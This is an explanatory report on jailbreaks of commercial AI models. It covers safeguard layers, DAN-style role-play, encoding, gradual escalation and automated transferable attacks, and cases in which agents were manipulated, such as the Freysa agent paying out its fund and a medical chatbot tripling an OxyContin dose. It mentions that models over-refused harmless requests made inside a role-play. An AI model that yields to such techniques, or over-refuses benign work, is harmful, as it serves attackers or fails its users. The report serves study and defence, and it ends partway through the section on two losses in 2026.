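# Jailbreaking of commercial AI models: documented cases, techniques and the effect of tools

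## What a jailbreak is and which safeguards it bypasses

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and respond to requests, or prompts, in ordinary language. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to them through chat apps and through programming interfaces that other businesses use to build products. A model that can explain how a virus infects a cell, or find a flaw in a program, could also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. The companies therefore add safeguards, which are any measures to keep people from misusing a model, whether inside the model, around it or at the level of customer accounts. In a jailbreak, the user gets past these safeguards through the prompt alone, without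 breaking into the company's computers or changing the model.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak mathematically. The attacker starts with a harmful request *P* that the model *M* would normally refuse, and applies a transformation *T* to produce a new prompt *T(P)*. The model returns a response *R = M(T(P))*. The jailbreak succeeds if a human or automated judge finds that *R* fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge compares *R* with *P* rather than *T(P)*, because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that the intent no longer shows.

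### One forbidden request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer asks a commercial model to write ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand money for the key. In a July 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic listed ransomware among the uses it intends to block in every case. Several layers of safeguards are meant to prevent a usable answer. Companies arrange these layers differently, and some run at the same time.

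Some safeguards depend on what the company knows about the customer before the model reads a request. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists identity checks, tiers of access and geographic restrictions among the possible controls. Companies can also consider an account's history. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its model GPT-6 Astra, describes a stricter setting for accounts OpenAI judges to be higher risk, under which the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. Account checks reveal little about what a customer wants on a given occasion, and a criminal with a new account and no record looks like any other new customer.

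The next safeguard is the input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Developers train classifiers on examples of permitted and forbidden text, then invite people to attack them. Such authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards in order to find weaknesses are called red-teaming. Checking every message thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so companies often begin with a cheap test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast first classifier that detects only whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity, and passes any that does to a slower, more thorough model. Anthropic likewise screens all traffic with a cheap check and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A plain request for ransomware is easy to catch,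 but the Frontier Model Forum notes that a malicious project is harder to detect when the attacker splits it into harmless-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts, because no single message looks wrong.

If the request gets through, the model may still decline it because of its refusal training. In this training, developers show the model examples of good refusals, or reward it for answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system working from written principles. The model processes the whole conversation, so it can respond to an intention that emerges over several messages. But the training changes the model's behaviour without removing its underlying abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that refuses a direct request may still comply when someone rephrases it, breaks it into parts or sets it in a different context. Developers can patch each gap as they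 find it, but the model may then also start refusing ordinary medical questions.

Once the model begins to write, an output classifier can check the answer. This gives the company a second chance to catch a harmful request, because a heavily disguised question may still produce a recognisable answer. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while another check determines whether to block it. Output checks can miss a disguised answer, and they have trouble with fragments, since part of a forbidden program may look exactly like part of a legitimate one.

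The last layer of safeguards reviews conversations after they happen. Anthropic said in a May 2025 safeguards report that it runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed. Staff may read flagged conversations, and the company can restrict or ban the account. Later review can detect patterns across many conversations, such as a user who keeps returning to the same forbidden goal, but it cannot take back an answer the user already has. Human review is also slow, and keeping the logs it depends on raises privacy problems. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into something harmful, which is about the hardest case for every layer.

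Security specialists call this use of several layers defence in depth. If three layers each missed one attempt in ten, and their misses were independent, only one attempt in a thousand would get past all three. Real layers are less independent than that, because a disguise that works on the input classifier may also work on the model. OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap by training Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers, though outsiders cannot easily tell how well this works.

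Much of cybersecurity and biology is dual use, meaning useful for both harmful and legitimate work. A company that wants to miss very few dangerous requests therefore has to block some that are probably fine. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin, and explains that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin produces false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months, and later rewrote the classifier's rules to let more benign work through.

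When safeguards have a wide safety margin, some jailbreaks unlock only requests that the company blocked out of caution and would not much mind the model answering. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks. It expects to see many of them, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune to jailbreaks.

### Four things that are not jailbreaks

People most often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model obeys someone other than its user. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. The danger is greatest for agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools. A tool is anything a model can operate, such as a browser, a command line, an email account or a payment system. OpenAI also uses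 the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, which is much closer to a jailbreak.

Someone who steals an account does not need to jailbreak the model to get whatever the owner could get. Some accounts have looser restrictions than others. OpenAI, for example, loosens them for vetted security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that an attacker could use a software flaw) under its standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. A thief with such an account would have little need of a jailbreak to get these exploits. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security for this access.

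Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and change them. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens, undid a model's safety training. The altered model then complies with plain requests, with no company classifier or account check to block them. An "unrestricted" AI advertised by a criminal may be one of these models or a jailbroken commercial model under a new name, and who could have stopped it depends on which it is.

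Developers and outside evaluators often test models with some or all safeguards switched off to learn what the model could do in the worst case. They sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals. A frightening result from such a test is evidence of the model's abilities but not of a jailbreak, because nobody had to defeat the safeguards to get it. Even OpenAI's published jailbreak scores for Astra come from tests without the production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of the service that customers use.

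### How broad, how often and how useful

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests with one technique. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, where anyone can check the answers. A narrow jailbreak might get one of these models to do long division and nothing else. A universal jailbreak would also get it to do algebra, geometry and the rest of mathematics.

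Sources differ on how wide a range of requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. In its 2025 report, Anthropic was most concerned about techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a domain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the word for added text that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. A jailbreak can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

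The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which a jailbreak is judged to have worked. If our mathematics model answers 40 of 100 forbidden questions, the rate is 40%. This measure is easy to misuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates set unlike things side by side, as if a medical trial compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The rate depends on how many tries are counted. A jailbreak with a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts. The rate also depends on the judge, which may be a person, a second AI system or a crude search for certain phrases. A judge that looks only for the absence of a refusal would count a wrong answer to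 the long division as a success.

The choice of test requests can matter even more. OpenAI tested two models on a set of high-risk biology prompts that it had used automated attackers to write, specifically to beat earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of them, and its successor Astra refused 97.3%. Sol's low score was therefore expected and doesn't show how it behaved with ordinary customers. Astra's improvement is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the test.

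Capability gain, or uplift, is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. Getting the mathematics model to do long division gives no capability gain to anyone with a pocket calculator. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would give no capability gain today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic has proposed a formal severity scale in which capability gain is one of four factors.

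### When the refusal goes but the answer is poor

Getting past a model's refusal does not necessarily produce a dangerous answer. Nikolić and colleagues tested jailbreaks on models trained to refuse mathematics questions. Every jailbreak got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, a loss they named the jailbreak tax. A user can spot errors in sums, but a novice often cannot spot them in a laboratory procedure, and an expert who can has less need of the model.

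Jailbreaking can make a model's answers worse, but this offers less protection than it did in 2025. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of performance in five Anthropic models with multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on jailbroken models giving bad answers.

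A better reason for calm is that a serious attack usually takes more than one good answer. Anthropic expected the attackers it had in mind to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. For biological weapons, OpenAI is similarly less worried about a single response that gets past one layer than about repeated, tailored help. This argument depends on later layers detecting the repetition, and it offers little reassurance when a single output, such as a new flaw in widely deployed software, is valuable by itself.

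### Grades of evidence

Reports of jailbreaks range from social media boasts to police files, and it helps to grade them by what they can prove.

1. A claim with screenshots shows that someone says a model gave a certain answer. Pictures are easy to fake or crop, and they seldom reveal which safeguards were active or whether the answer was correct. A spoken report without documents is weaker still.
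2. A reproduced test shows that the technique works more than once, ideally for someone other than its discoverer and on a named version of the model. OpenAI asks its outside testers to hand over records of their attacks for this reason. It also gives them feedback on which layer blocked an attempt, which ordinary attackers do not get, so a tester's success does not prove that a stranger would have managed the same.
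3. A company's confirmation carries weight because the company has the logs and can rerun the attack on its own system. It also has an interest in making the problem sound small.
4. Harm to a victim, such as stolen data or lost money, shows that the consequences were real.

A single case can move between these grades. When US officials learned in June 2026 of a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic at first described the evidence as merely "verbal", according to CNAS, while the government cited a highly credible partner. Hayum proposed a standing government process to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on other models. By the end of the month Anthropic had confirmed the bypass and trained a new classifier against it. The danger of the bypass remained in dispute, with Anthropic maintaining that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also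 do.

Even when the harm to a victim is beyond dispute, the jailbroken model's part in it may still be disputed, since the attacker may have had other tools that would have caused the same damage. An investigator has to examine what the model contributed, and often only the company that runs it has the records needed.

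## Role-play prompts, long conversations and automated attacks, 2022 to 2024

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat app that ran on its GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI (2022) warned at launch that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions despite its refusal training. The company also filtered some kinds of unsafe content, but expected the filter to miss some of it and to flag some safe content. It planned regular updates based on users' reports, and was especially interested in harmful answers that could occur when users were not trying to provoke them.

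Many people tried to get past ChatGPT's refusals. According to a post in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, users succeeded in less than a day. Almost a week after the release, the post's author tried the known methods and found that some no longer worked, apparently because OpenAI had patched them.

### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known jailbreak of the period comes from a Reddit post of December 2022. A 22-year-old student who gave his name only as Walker told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who was free of the usual rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, in character, offered opinions on Hitler, blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's murder and predicted to the minute when AI would escape human control. These answers were worthless as information, but they showed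 that a short role-play prompt could get past the model's refusals on several subjects. CNAS counts DAN as a universal jailbreak because it worked on subjects as different as hacking, chemical weapons and sexual content.

Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected that OpenAI was responsible. The company declined to comment, but its technology chief had told the newspaper in December that it was now updating the model every week. Users changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023 a simple pretence was no longer enough, and version 5.0, which went viral, added an empty threat against the character. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, explained that a threat could work because the model computes which words are likely to come next, and the plausible reply to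 a threat is to give in.

*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) profiled Alex Albert, a student who had set up Jailbreak Chat, a site where visitors shared prompts and voted on how well they worked. (The term "jailbreak" earlier referred to removing Apple's restrictions from iPhones.) OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from the results, but that it would warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was considering paying people who found weak spots.

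In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, after working on its behaviour for six months and having more than 50 outside experts test it. The company reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. One popular role-play prompt from Albert's site worked only occasionally on GPT-4, but another user soon sent him one that worked.

At this stage, companies mainly responded to jailbreaks by patching them. *GPT-4 Release*, a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes OpenAI using reviewers and automated systems to detect misuse and develop patches against future jailbreaks. This was reasonable as long as each new prompt had to come from a person with time to spare, because a company that updates its model every week can hope to keep up with hobbyists. In its GPT-4 announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks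 still existed and that it also needed to monitor for abuse. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Metz that he expected a race in which old jailbreaks would stop working and people would find new ones.

### 1,405 jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord and the web

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how common jailbreaks were and how well they worked, which newspaper stories about single prompts could not show. They collected 15,140 prompts, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Going by the labels that the platforms' users had given them, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. The collection has gaps, particularly at the beginning. Its earliest DAN prompt dates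 from 8 January 2023, some weeks after Walker's post.

Most of the people who wrote the jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 632 shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as these came out. When the researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording, they found 131 clusters of prompts, which they call "communities". Nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for 42 days on average, while the 11 largest lasted an average of 208 days. Some Discord users asked one another not to pass their prompts on, so that the companies would not notice them, and one such cluster took 142 days to reach Reddit. The count of 1,405 jailbreaks is therefore best treated as a minimum.

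To test how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 large clusters and combined them with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 tests, and ran these on six models. The three commercial models were the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question instead of refusing or describing the subject in general terms. The table gives the attack success rates for the commercial models, both overall and for the questions about illegal activity.

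| Model and questions | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all subjects | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5, illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4, all subjects | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4, illegal activity | 1.3% | 54.4% | 100% |
| PaLM 2, all subjects | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| PaLM 2, illegal activity | 12.7% | 49.3% | 85.3% |

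GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, mainly because the list included subjects such as political lobbying and financial advice, which OpenAI's policy restricted but the model seldom refused. Jailbreaks could add little on these subjects, and sometimes they caused refusals. One prompt made GPT-3.5 decline to write campaign emails because the task did not suit the character it was playing. The questions about illegal activity are a better test, since the models refused them when asked directly. On those questions, the average jailbreak raised GPT-4's answer rate from about 1% to 54%, and the most effective one got an answer every time.

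Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. That does not prove that it worked on every version of ChatGPT during that time, so the researchers repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% in March 2023 and 67.1% in June. Yet many users had seen their prompts stop working within days. Perhaps the app had protections that the versions for developers lacked. Some users may also have mistaken random variation for a patch, since ChatGPT could respond differently to the same prompt on a second try, as OpenAI had pointed out at the launch.

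In the November 2023 version, the average success rate fell to 10.3% and the best prompt's to 47.7%. The model answered 41.6% of the questions without a jailbreak, so using one made an answer much less likely on average. The model even refused to add one and one when the request was placed inside a well-known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably introduced an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves.

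The safeguard recognised the prompts mostly by their wording. When the researchers altered 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the best success rate rose back to 85.7%, and they typically needed fewer than ten attempts to get past the safeguard. Three lesser-known prompts still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes. The separate filters of 2023 did not help much either. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the average success rate on GPT-3.5 by 9.1 percentage points, and two products from other developers lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9 points. Much stronger classifiers did not arrive until 2025.

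### Two reasons why refusal training fails

The most influential explanation of why jailbreaks work came from the University of California, Berkeley, in July 2023. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because a model is trained in stages. Developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. During the later training, they keep the model close to its original state so that it does not lose its abilities. These objectives usually agree, but a user can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way. The model then sometimes complies with the harmful request. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, most of which the model refused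 when asked plainly. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 25% of the requests when they came with instructions that conflicted with a refusal, and to none when those instructions were reversed to remove the conflict.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand a kind of input but its safety training has not taught it to refuse requests in that form. This can happen because the model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection, while its safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them presumably in ordinary language. The researchers put the 32 requests into a standard computer encoding that looks like gibberish to most people. GPT-4 answered 34% of them. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, because in 91% of cases it did not understand the request. GPT-4's greater ability therefore made it vulnerable to an attack that rarely worked on GPT-3.5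 Turbo.

If this account is right, bigger models will not solve the problem by themselves, because more data and computing power do not remove the conflict between objectives, and each new ability gives the safety training more to cover. Wei and colleagues also argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it protects, since a simple filter that cannot decode a message cannot detect that it is dangerous. This is a demanding standard, because a filter as large as the model would make every answer much more expensive.

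The evidence for the two causes is good but indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published details of their training, so the researchers could only test whether jailbreaks designed around each cause worked as predicted. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the theory a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were not sufficiently understood. But no rival explanation seems to have replaced it, and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) still cited the same two causes more than three years later.

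### The main families of technique

The two causes also help to sort the techniques that people published in these years, although some techniques draw on both.

Role-play is mainly a case of competing objectives, because the model has to choose between staying in character and refusing. In the Berkeley tests, the most effective role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. It never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. That training also led Claude to refuse a harmless request made inside one of these role-plays. Related jailbreaks use ordinary persuasion, such as appeals to emotion, authority or logic. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* summarises research in which persuasion raised success rates substantially and stronger models were sometimes easier to persuade than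 weaker ones.

Disguised and translated requests exploit gaps in what refusal training covers. The encoded requests put to GPT-4 are one example, and Claude v1.3 answered 38% of them, slightly more than GPT-4 did. Other disguises include ciphers, deliberate misspellings and less common languages. Translation is hard for developers to guard against because they also want their models to be good at languages. At its launch, GPT-4 did better on an academic test in Latvian, Welsh and Swahili than GPT-3.5 had done in English. This is useful to people who speak those languages, but refusal training then has to work in every one of them.

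In gradual escalation, the user starts with an acceptable request and moves towards the forbidden goal in small steps, so that each message looks like a natural continuation of the one before. This probably works both because the model tends to carry on with what it has begun and because safety training may include few examples of long, slow approaches. Wei and colleagues tested only single prompts on GPT-4 and Claude, and listed attacks over several rounds among the open questions. Researchers soon took up the question, and the survey by Xu and colleagues includes three such methods from 2024 alone. People can vary these conversations so much that a company cannot compile a list of them to block, as it could with copies of DAN.

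Very long inputs became possible as companies increased the amount of text a model could take in. GPT-4 launched with room for 8,192 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), and a limited-access version could take 32,768, or about 50 pages. A long input can bury a forbidden request among many others, another situation that safety training may not cover. On a smaller scale, placing the request among a series of unrelated ones worked on 44% of the Berkeley requests with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude v1.3. Length alone does not seem to be enough. Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a jailbreak's length and its success on GPT-3.5, but their jailbreaks averaged only 555 tokens, so this is weak evidence about inputs of dozens of pages.

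In automated search, a program rather than a person writes and tests the prompts. Some programs generate many variations on existing jailbreaks, and others use one AI model to write prompts that attack another. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* cites a system of the first kind that succeeded more than 90% of the time on models such as ChatGPT, even when it started from weak prompts.

The Claude result shows the limits of fixing one family of jailbreaks at a time. Anthropic's training seems to have stopped role-play attacks completely, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the researchers' other techniques worked on Claude v1.3. At least one technique also worked on GPT-4 for each request. On another 317 requests that both models would normally refuse, at least one of three techniques worked 96% of the time with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. These figures overstate the danger because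 they allow several tries and ignore whether the answers were correct, but they still show that the models' refusals were unreliable.

### Attacks that carried over from open-weight models

On 27 July 2023, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, published a paper on automated attacks. They had developed the attacks on open-weight models and found that the same attacks also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. This made it much harder for companies to believe that they could eventually deal with jailbreaks by working through a long list of clever prompts.

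This surprised even the researchers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* reports that they had been working on Meta's open model, and Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while they were discussing the results. With an open-weight model, an attacker's program can use the parameters to search for text that makes a refusal less likely. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their models' parameters secret, which should have ruled out this kind of search. But attackers could search on a smaller free model and then use the text they found on the commercial one. Secrecy still made an attack harder, but by much less than people had assumed.

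The companies had received the paper's strings of text a few days before publication and could block them, but they could not block every attack of the same kind. Cade Metz (2023) quoted Kolter in The New York Times as saying that "you can create as many of these attacks as you want" in a short time. Patching had depended on new jailbreaks appearing slowly, and now a program could produce them faster than any company could collect them. Computer scientists had already spent nearly a decade trying to protect image-recognition systems from similar attacks, without success.

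Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also worked at Google, called the paper a "game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its safeguards. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the automation was a big deal and the transfer to commercial models an even bigger one. In response to the paper, Anthropic said there was more work to be done, OpenAI said it was consistently working to make its models more robust, and Google said it would keep improving the protections it had built into Bard.

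The finding also added to an existing dispute about open-weight models. Critics of Meta's decision to give its models away could now argue that these helped people attack other companies' models as well. Meta replied that openness speeds up progress and improves understanding of the risks. The finding gives this argument some support, since an open model allowed university researchers to discover the weakness and warn the companies.

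Companies kept patching but came to rely on it less, and put more effort into classifiers that judge what a request or answer is about, whatever its wording. Patching has also become faster. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system, already in commercial use, in which AI agents watch live traffic for new kinds of jailbreak and update the classifier whenever they confirm one. Its developers still find that jailbreaks keep emerging and that current safeguards struggle with them, and more powerful automated attacks followed in 2026. Defenders still have the basic disadvantage they had in ChatGPT's first week, which is that an attacker needs to find only one way in, as Xu and colleagues point out.

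Most jailbroken answers in 2023 were rude, false or available from a search engine, and Fredrikson thought the direct harm from getting a chatbot to produce such material might not be especially severe. He was more worried about what would happen when companies built the same models into systems that act without a person watching.

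## Jailbreaks that changed what an AI system decided or did, 2023 to 2026

Businesses were already building the kind of system that worried Fredrikson. From 2023 they connected language models to shop websites, and later to payment systems, machines and customer records. Someone who jailbreaks such a system may want a discount, a payment or a new password rather than forbidden text, and the business would have refused the request if its staff had understood what was happening.

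The safeguards also differ. OpenAI can train a model to refuse requests for ransomware, but the company does not know what a car dealer charges. The dealer or its supplier has to specify what the model may agree to, usually in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message.

Few cases have been confirmed. In most of them, pranksters, players or researchers were showing what was possible. The two clearest losses date from 2026, and one was probably not a jailbreak.

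### The car for a dollar

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer, when he noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT. He asked it to write a piece of computer code, and it did. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), screenshots of the exchange went viral and other people began trying to make the bot act against the dealer's interests. One of them got it to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that the bot described the offer as legally binding.

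The bot's offer was not binding, and the dealer seems to have lost no money. The bot was set up to answer shoppers' questions, and there is no sign that it could complete a sale. The manipulation was probably a case of competing objectives, since a customer-service bot has to be agreeable to the customer and also serve the dealer's interests.

Fullpath, which supplied the bot to several hundred dealers, shut it down on the Watsonville site. When The Autopian tried the dealers' chatbots about a day after the first reports, they refused every question unrelated to cars. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that people had spent hours on the bot and that most of their attempts had failed. Business Insider read some of the logs and agreed that the bot had often resisted.

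In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa discusses a small British business whose chatbot reportedly produced a coupon code for 80% off after a customer had worked on it for an hour. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it. The story comes from a social media post, so it may not be true. But it raises the legal question of whether a business has to honour a promise from a bot that appeared to have the authority to make it, for example because the bot could issue an official-looking coupon code.

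### The Freysa contest

Freysa was an agent that guarded a prize fund in a public game that opened on 22 November 2024. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and it had a tool for transferring the whole fund to the sender. The system prompt and source code were public, so players could study them. In *0xfreysa/agent*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) called the game in effect a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive, using the term "prompt injection" broadly to include a user's own messages.

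In a crypto challenge, players paid to send messages to Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a prize fund. The first message cost $10, and the price rose with each one, reaching $444.36. In total, 195 people sent 482 messages. The sender of the last one won $47,316.05, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. The winner had misled Freysa about what its payout tool was for, so that handing over the fund looked like accepting a donation.

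Only one of the 482 messages sent to Freysa worked, a low attack success rate of about 0.2%, but that message was enough to make the agent pay out its entire fund. A chatbot can still refuse later requests after giving one forbidden answer, but an agent that has paid out its whole fund has no money left to protect.

The other players bore most of the cost, since 70% of their fees went into the fund. They had paid to enter a game that somebody might win, so this was a demonstration with real money, not a theft. The operator had no breach to repair, and The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans* describes the payout as only the end of the first game.

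### Robots that run on language models

Also in 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested jailbreaks on a four-legged robot, a wheeled research vehicle and a self-driving simulator, all of which used language models to decide how to move. The university's engineering school reported that the jailbreaks worked 100% of the time on all three. George Pappas, one of the researchers, concluded that language models were not yet safe enough to use in the physical world.

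No customer suffered a loss, and one of the three systems existed only in software. The researchers told the robots' manufacturers and leading AI companies about their findings before publishing. Amin Karbasi, a Yale professor who took no part in the work, thought it raised the potential harm of jailbreaking to a new level. In Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, he warns that language models that control robots can pose "a serious, tangible threat". The tests are two years old and prove little about the robots on sale now.

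### Doctronic's medical chatbot and the Utah pilot

Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs an online clinic and a public medical chatbot. Around the start of 2026, it also launched a pilot in Utah in which an AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions. The state had waived some of its rules to allow this.

In January the security firm Mindgard tested the public chatbot by giving it invented announcements from medical authorities. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the chatbot then tripled the standard dose of OxyContin, an addictive painkiller, and reclassified methamphetamine as an "unrestricted therapeutic". It also accepted the false claim that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines.

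The chatbot had told the researchers that its knowledge ended in June 2024, so it could not tell whether a later announcement was real. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News for *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) that language models have no built-in way to separate information from instructions. Developers also cannot simply train a medical assistant to ignore such announcements, because it should change its advice when regulators change theirs.

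Mindgard did not test the system that handles Utah's prescriptions. That system can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a doctor has already prescribed them. It is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as OxyContin. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said the system looks up the medication in the patient's records and checks the dose against outside databases. He argued that Mindgard had shown only that people can get a chatbot to write unsafe text, and that such text does not authorise a prescription. Garraghan replied that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The Next Web (2026) called the difference between the two systems reassuring but not conclusive.

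Pavelle's argument is stronger on OxyContin, because Doctronic excludes controlled substances from all its programmes. So Mindgard manipulated medical advice, but nobody has shown a manipulated prescription. Axios points to a less dramatic risk that a user could influence the system's refill recommendations or medical summaries within a session. A false summary might matter if a doctor relied on it.

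Mindgard wrote to Doctronic on 23 January and got an automated reply two days later that the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January that the flaws were still there, and two days later Doctronic's support system closed the case again. Axios reported in March that, according to the researchers, the flaws persisted.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The state did change parts of the pilot. Its slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, list outside validation of Doctronic's data, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug. These changes may well be improvements, but they do not directly address patients who set out to deceive the system.

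About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", a group that does not include Mindgard's testers or attackers.

### Two losses in 2026

Bankr lets people manage cryptocurrency wallets by posting on X. It automatically creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In March 2025 a user got Grok to propose a name for a new cryptocurrency, DRB, which was then created through Bankr. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that Bankr afterwards stopped responding to Grok's commands.

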